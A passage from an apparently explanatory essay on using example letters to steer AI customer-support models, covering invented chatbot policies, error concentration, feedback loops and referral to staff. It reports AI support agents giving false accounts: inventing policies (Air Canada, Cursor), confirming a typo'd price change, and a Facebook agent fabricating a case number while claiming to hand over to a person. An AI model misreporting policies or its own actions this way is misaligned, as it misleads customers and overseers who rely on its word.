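Requests that fell under more than one rule made up less than half of the exchanges but accounted for 79% of the errors. This is better evidence about ordinary use than the simulation, although it comes from one company and the study doesn't describe the prompts. A shop's letters are unlikely to help with such requests, because each letter tends to illustrate one rule and the number of possible combinations of rules soon exceeds the number of letters in the file.

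### Policies that did not exist

Some chatbots have told customers about policies their companies never had. The best-documented case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused. Its actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, excluded requests made after travel.

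Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but denied liability for them. The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to think one part of the airline's website was less accurate than another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The principle behind the ruling is much like the shop's norm. If a model refused the customer who lost £400 by following the shop's advice, that customer might win in court, at least in British Columbia.

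In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that switching devices logged them out. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that a support email signed "Sam" told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and there was no such policy. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder acknowledged the error.

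In 2026, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription would change from 48 rolls for $66 to 24 rolls for $69.50. The 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer queried it, an AI agent replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls (CXM, *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*). Mitchell (2026) adds in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the reply came from the "Customer Happiness Team", apologised for unclear messaging and mentioned the company's wish to be transparent. The company shut the agent down. Its co-founder had told most customers that prices would rise by "a few dollars", and an employee who knew this would probably have suspected the typo.

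None of these accounts contains evidence that in-context examples caused the error. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The cases are relevant because they show what can happen when a company's ordinary support channel gives a wrong answer in the usual tone.

### Trust that the decisions have not earned

People normally treat a company's voice as a sign of where a message comes from. This is usually sensible, because someone who writes like the company's staff probably works there and has learned its rules. Few-shot prompting breaks this connection by letting a model pick up the voice from a few example letters without learning the rules. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) similarly points out that invented policies carry the same authority as real ones when they come through a company's support channel.

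A model's reassuring tone could hide bad decisions. In the field study at the software company, customers' requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter after the assistant arrived. This seems to have been a real improvement, since agents solved at least as many problems as before. But if a model made worse decisions in the same tone, fewer customers might ask for a manager when they needed one. The customer who lost £400, for example, would have more reason to question a clumsy refusal than a reassuring one.

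Staff can also rely too much on a model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, although the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. The agents may have found it easier to accept an adequate suggestion than to write a better reply. Style can also affect how expert readers and automatic judges assess content, so a reviewer who skims the shop's outgoing letters may notice few problems.

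These are reasons to expect misplaced trust, but neither field study measured it directly. Researchers could do so by giving customers the same wrong decision in either the house voice or a neutral one and comparing how many challenge it.

### Where the errors gather

A model that copies the shop's past letters will do well on complaints that resemble them. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 complaints a year, and copying gives the same answer as following the norm in 950 of them. In another 30, the customer lost £30 through his own mistake, and in the last 20, the customer lost £400 by following the shop's advice. A model that pays small sums and refuses large ones decides 95% of the complaints correctly, but it wrongly pays out £900 and wrongly withholds £8,000. The 20 large claims are 2% of the complaints and about 90% of the money wrongly paid or withheld.

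A summary of customer ratings might not reveal this. The errors also affect different people, since the shop pays for the small refunds while customers who trusted its advice bear the loss of the unpaid £8,000.

Hard cases can be common. In the unnamed company's chatbots, nearly half of the exchanges involved more than one rule. An organization needs to count its own hard cases before deciding that a model's failures on them are tolerable.

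### How a mistake becomes an example

If the shop adds the model's letters to its file, a wrong refund becomes a precedent. A search for similar cases is then likely to find it when another customer asks for £30 after a mistake of their own.

A simple formula shows when this matters. Let *w* be the share of wrong decisions among the similar cases in the file, *a* the model's error rate when they are all correct, and *b* a measure of how strongly the model follows the record. Its error rate is then

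*e* = *a* + *b* × *w*

If all its decisions go into the file unchecked and gradually replace the old ones, *w* eventually equals *e*, and the error rate settles at *a* / (1 − *b*). If staff correct half of the errors first, it settles at *a* / (1 − *b*/2). Here are the results for a model that makes 5% errors with a clean file:

| How strongly the model follows the record (*b*) | Long-run error rate, unchecked | Long-run error rate, half corrected |
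|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 8.3% |

So the errors don't necessarily grow without limit, and the danger depends heavily on the model. When Yao and colleagues reversed every decision in a searchable store, DeepSeek's approvals moved about 25 points towards the wrong records, a *b* of roughly 0.25. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable shift. All three models had a written policy in the prompt, and a model given only letters would probably follow them more.

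The software company's assistant had a similar training loop, since its developer kept training it on top agents' conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that these agents will contribute fewer original solutions if they accept more of its suggestions. They found no decline during the study. Agents who got a later version of the assistant improved as much in their first month as those who got an early one. In the toilet paper case, an error spread without any training when the AI agent confirmed a mistake already in the company's own email.

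### What staff no longer discuss

The photocopier technicians Orr studied worked out difficult repairs by talking about them, and a shop's staff probably settle much of their norm the same way. When a model answers every complaint, staff no longer have to ask the manager about unclear cases, such as whether a shrug counts as advice. The shop may then have no agreed answer when a customer sues over such a case, and no new reasoning to add to the examples it gives the model.

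This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, and some points the other way. At the software company, managers coached each agent once a week, but they could review only a few conversations and often just pointed out poor numbers. The assistant offered specific suggestions during every chat, and the outage results indicate that agents who used them learned something. Fewer new agents left as well, which gives a company more experienced people. But agents still handled every chat themselves, so these results can't show what would happen to their judgement if a model replaced them.

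### When style is enough, and when it is better

For a lot of office work, an organization only needs its examples to convey style. If a clerk has decided to pay the £400 and asks a model to write the letter, the model needs the decision, the facts and examples of how the organization writes, but not the reasons for the decision. The same is true of turning notes into a report or putting invoices into a standard layout.

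Better wording has real value in customer support, even if it is only a matter of style, because agents spend much of their day dealing with frustrated people. When the software company's agents got the assistant, their writing became easier to understand and more fluent in American English, especially among agents in the Philippines. Customers' messages also became noticeably more positive.

Style can also go wrong by itself. Woolworths, a supermarket chain, tried to make its AI agent Olive more personable, and according to Mitchell, Olive began to mention its "mother" to customers unprompted. The company reversed the change. A person who reads a draft before sending it can spot a mistake like this at once, but not a wrong refund.

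Learning the style without the norm can even be an advantage if the old decisions were unfair. A model that learned the selection panel's practice at St George's would have kept rejecting applicants because of their race or sex. An organization with such a history should write a new policy for its decisions and use its old letters only as examples of tone, if it uses them at all.

### Choosing by what a mistake would cost

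Developers' guidance gives examples a fairly modest role. Anthropic recommends them as a reliable way to control the format, tone and structure of a model's output, and says they can also improve accuracy. OpenAI describes them as a way to steer a model towards a new task without fine-tuning, alongside written instructions.

The evidence supports choosing a method by how much depends on the decision:

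| What the model does | What the organization should provide |
|---|---|
| Writes up decisions that staff have made | Examples alone |
| Makes cheap, reversible decisions by a norm that staff can't yet state | Examples with reasons and contrasting cases |
| Makes decisions by a norm that staff can state | A written policy, with examples if tests show that they help |
| Receives a request involving a large sum, several rules or something new | Referral to a person |

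Models imitate company emails fairly well, which suggests that examples alone are suitable when the model only has to get the wording right. The example letters should cover varied subjects.

Reasons and contrasting cases become useful when the letters have to convey a decision. Training on contrasting cases largely stopped Tian and colleagues' agents from misapplying exceptions. Most of the evidence that reasons help also comes from training, so a shop should expect less from a few sentences in a prompt. It should have staff review these decisions and write the rule down as soon as the reviews make it clear.

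A written policy is the better starting point whenever someone can state the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did far better in NormGym once it was told the norm. Adding past cases to a policy has had mixed effects. It helped one model moderate Reddit posts but made two stronger models agree less often with people about approvals. The manager can use her test to find out which effect to expect. If the letters make decisions worse, she could use one prompt with only the policy and the complaint to produce a decision, then a second with the letters and that decision to produce the reply. This keeps the old outcomes from influencing the new decision, although she would still need to check that the reply hasn't changed it.

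Even a full policy leaves some requests that a model shouldn't decide. The models tested in COPAL were given every rule, and the best still got about one in six of the hard combinations wrong. Referral is the obvious safeguard, but models can't be relied on to identify the requests that need it. Error rates ranged from 17% to 53% on COPAL requests that called for a handover or a change of procedure. It is safer for ordinary software to apply the simplest conditions, for example by sending every claim over £100 to a member of staff. That rule would catch the £400 request but miss the £30 one, where a mistake would cost the shop little.

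The handover to a person also has to work. In April 2026, a man who had spent days trying to change his Facebook page name asked the company's AI support agent whether it was really passing his case to a person. Mitchell recounts that it said yes and gave him a case number, then said when he questioned it further that it had made the number up. Under a California law that takes effect in January 2027, companies with revenue above $500 million must connect a customer to an employee within 15 minutes or arrange to call back. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports fines of up to $5,000 per violation.

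Staff who receive a referred complaint should read it before any letter the model has drafted, because a fluent draft makes the decision in it easy to accept. They can then record their own decision with a sentence explaining it. A few of those records, including refusals, would make much better examples than the eight letters the manager started with.
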